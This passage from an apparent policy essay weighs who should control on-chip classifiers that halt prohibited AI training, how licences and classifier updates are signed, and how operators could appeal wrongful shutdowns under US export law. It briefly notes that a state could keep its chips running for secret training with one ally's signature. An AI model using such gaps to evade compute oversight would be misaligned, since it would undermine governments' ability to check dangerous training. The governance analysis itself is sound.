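Manufacturers are the simplest choice to control the classifiers. Nvidia already signs its chips' firmware, knows the hardware best, and could fix faults without needing other parties to agree. But it would be policing customers whose business it wants to keep, and the US government could order it to change the classifier. Competitors and foreign states would have good reason to distrust it. Nvidia also receives the telemetry from Fleet Intelligence, so the same company would both hold the evidence and be able to act on it.

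A government regulator would be more accountable to its own public, and could combine a chip's reports with inspections and sales records. The June text would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. But foreign buyers would have no vote in that government, and might suspect that it would stop their chips during a trade dispute. Splitting the key between agencies, as Clipper did, would not solve this.

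Joint control suits a treaty better, but licences involve the same trade-off as updates over how many parties must sign. If a licence needed many signatures, a few hostile states could stop another country's chips by refusing to sign. If it needed only two, a state secretly training a model could keep its chips running with the help of one ally.

The parties could reduce the problem by dividing these powers among different bodies. The manufacturer might sign repairs to ordinary firmware, while several governments approve changes to the classifier. A separate authority might renew licences automatically unless an independent panel orders it to stop. A manufacturer's engineer could then fix a cooling fault quickly without being able to change what counts as prohibited work. However, each additional body adds administration, and a slow panel could delay the response to an emergency.

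### Appealing against a wrongful stop

An operator whose chips stop by mistake would start losing money immediately. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a 30-day review would cost the operator $14.4 million in revenue, not counting customers who left. A right of appeal is of little use if the appeal takes months, because the company could be bankrupt by then.

US export law would give an operator limited help in challenging a decision. The June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to the new requirements. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. An operator could still raise constitutional claims or appeal within the Commerce Department. The decision stays in effect during that appeal unless the department agrees to suspend it.

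This may be acceptable for a licence to ship chips abroad, where a mistaken refusal usually delays a sale, but it would be a poor model for a device that can halt a working data centre. The June text requires the rules on reporting suspected smuggling to allow a reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism. Those rules do not deal with wrongful shutdowns, since the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require shutdowns.

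American constitutional law might require more for chips inside the country. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Court has allowed looser rules for inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. It is an open question whether AI data centres would count as one. A law that licensed them and specified the monitoring would have a better chance of being upheld than a general order to report whatever the chips were doing.

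A workable appeal would need a record that neither side could alter. Each time it stopped a job, the chip could sign the readings, the score, the threshold and the hash of the classifier. A day of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings takes up only about 3 megabytes per chip. The operator could give the record to an independent laboratory, which would run the same classifier to see whether it got the same score. A matching score would show only that the classifier had run as designed. To show that it had misclassified the job, the operator would have to let the laboratory run the job on another chip or explain the job under a confidentiality agreement.

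The law could set a short deadline, perhaps 48 hours, after which the chips would restart at reduced speed unless the regulator produced evidence beyond the classifier's score. This might give an operator who was breaking the rules a little more training time. Compensation for mistaken stops would give the regulator a reason to improve the classifier.
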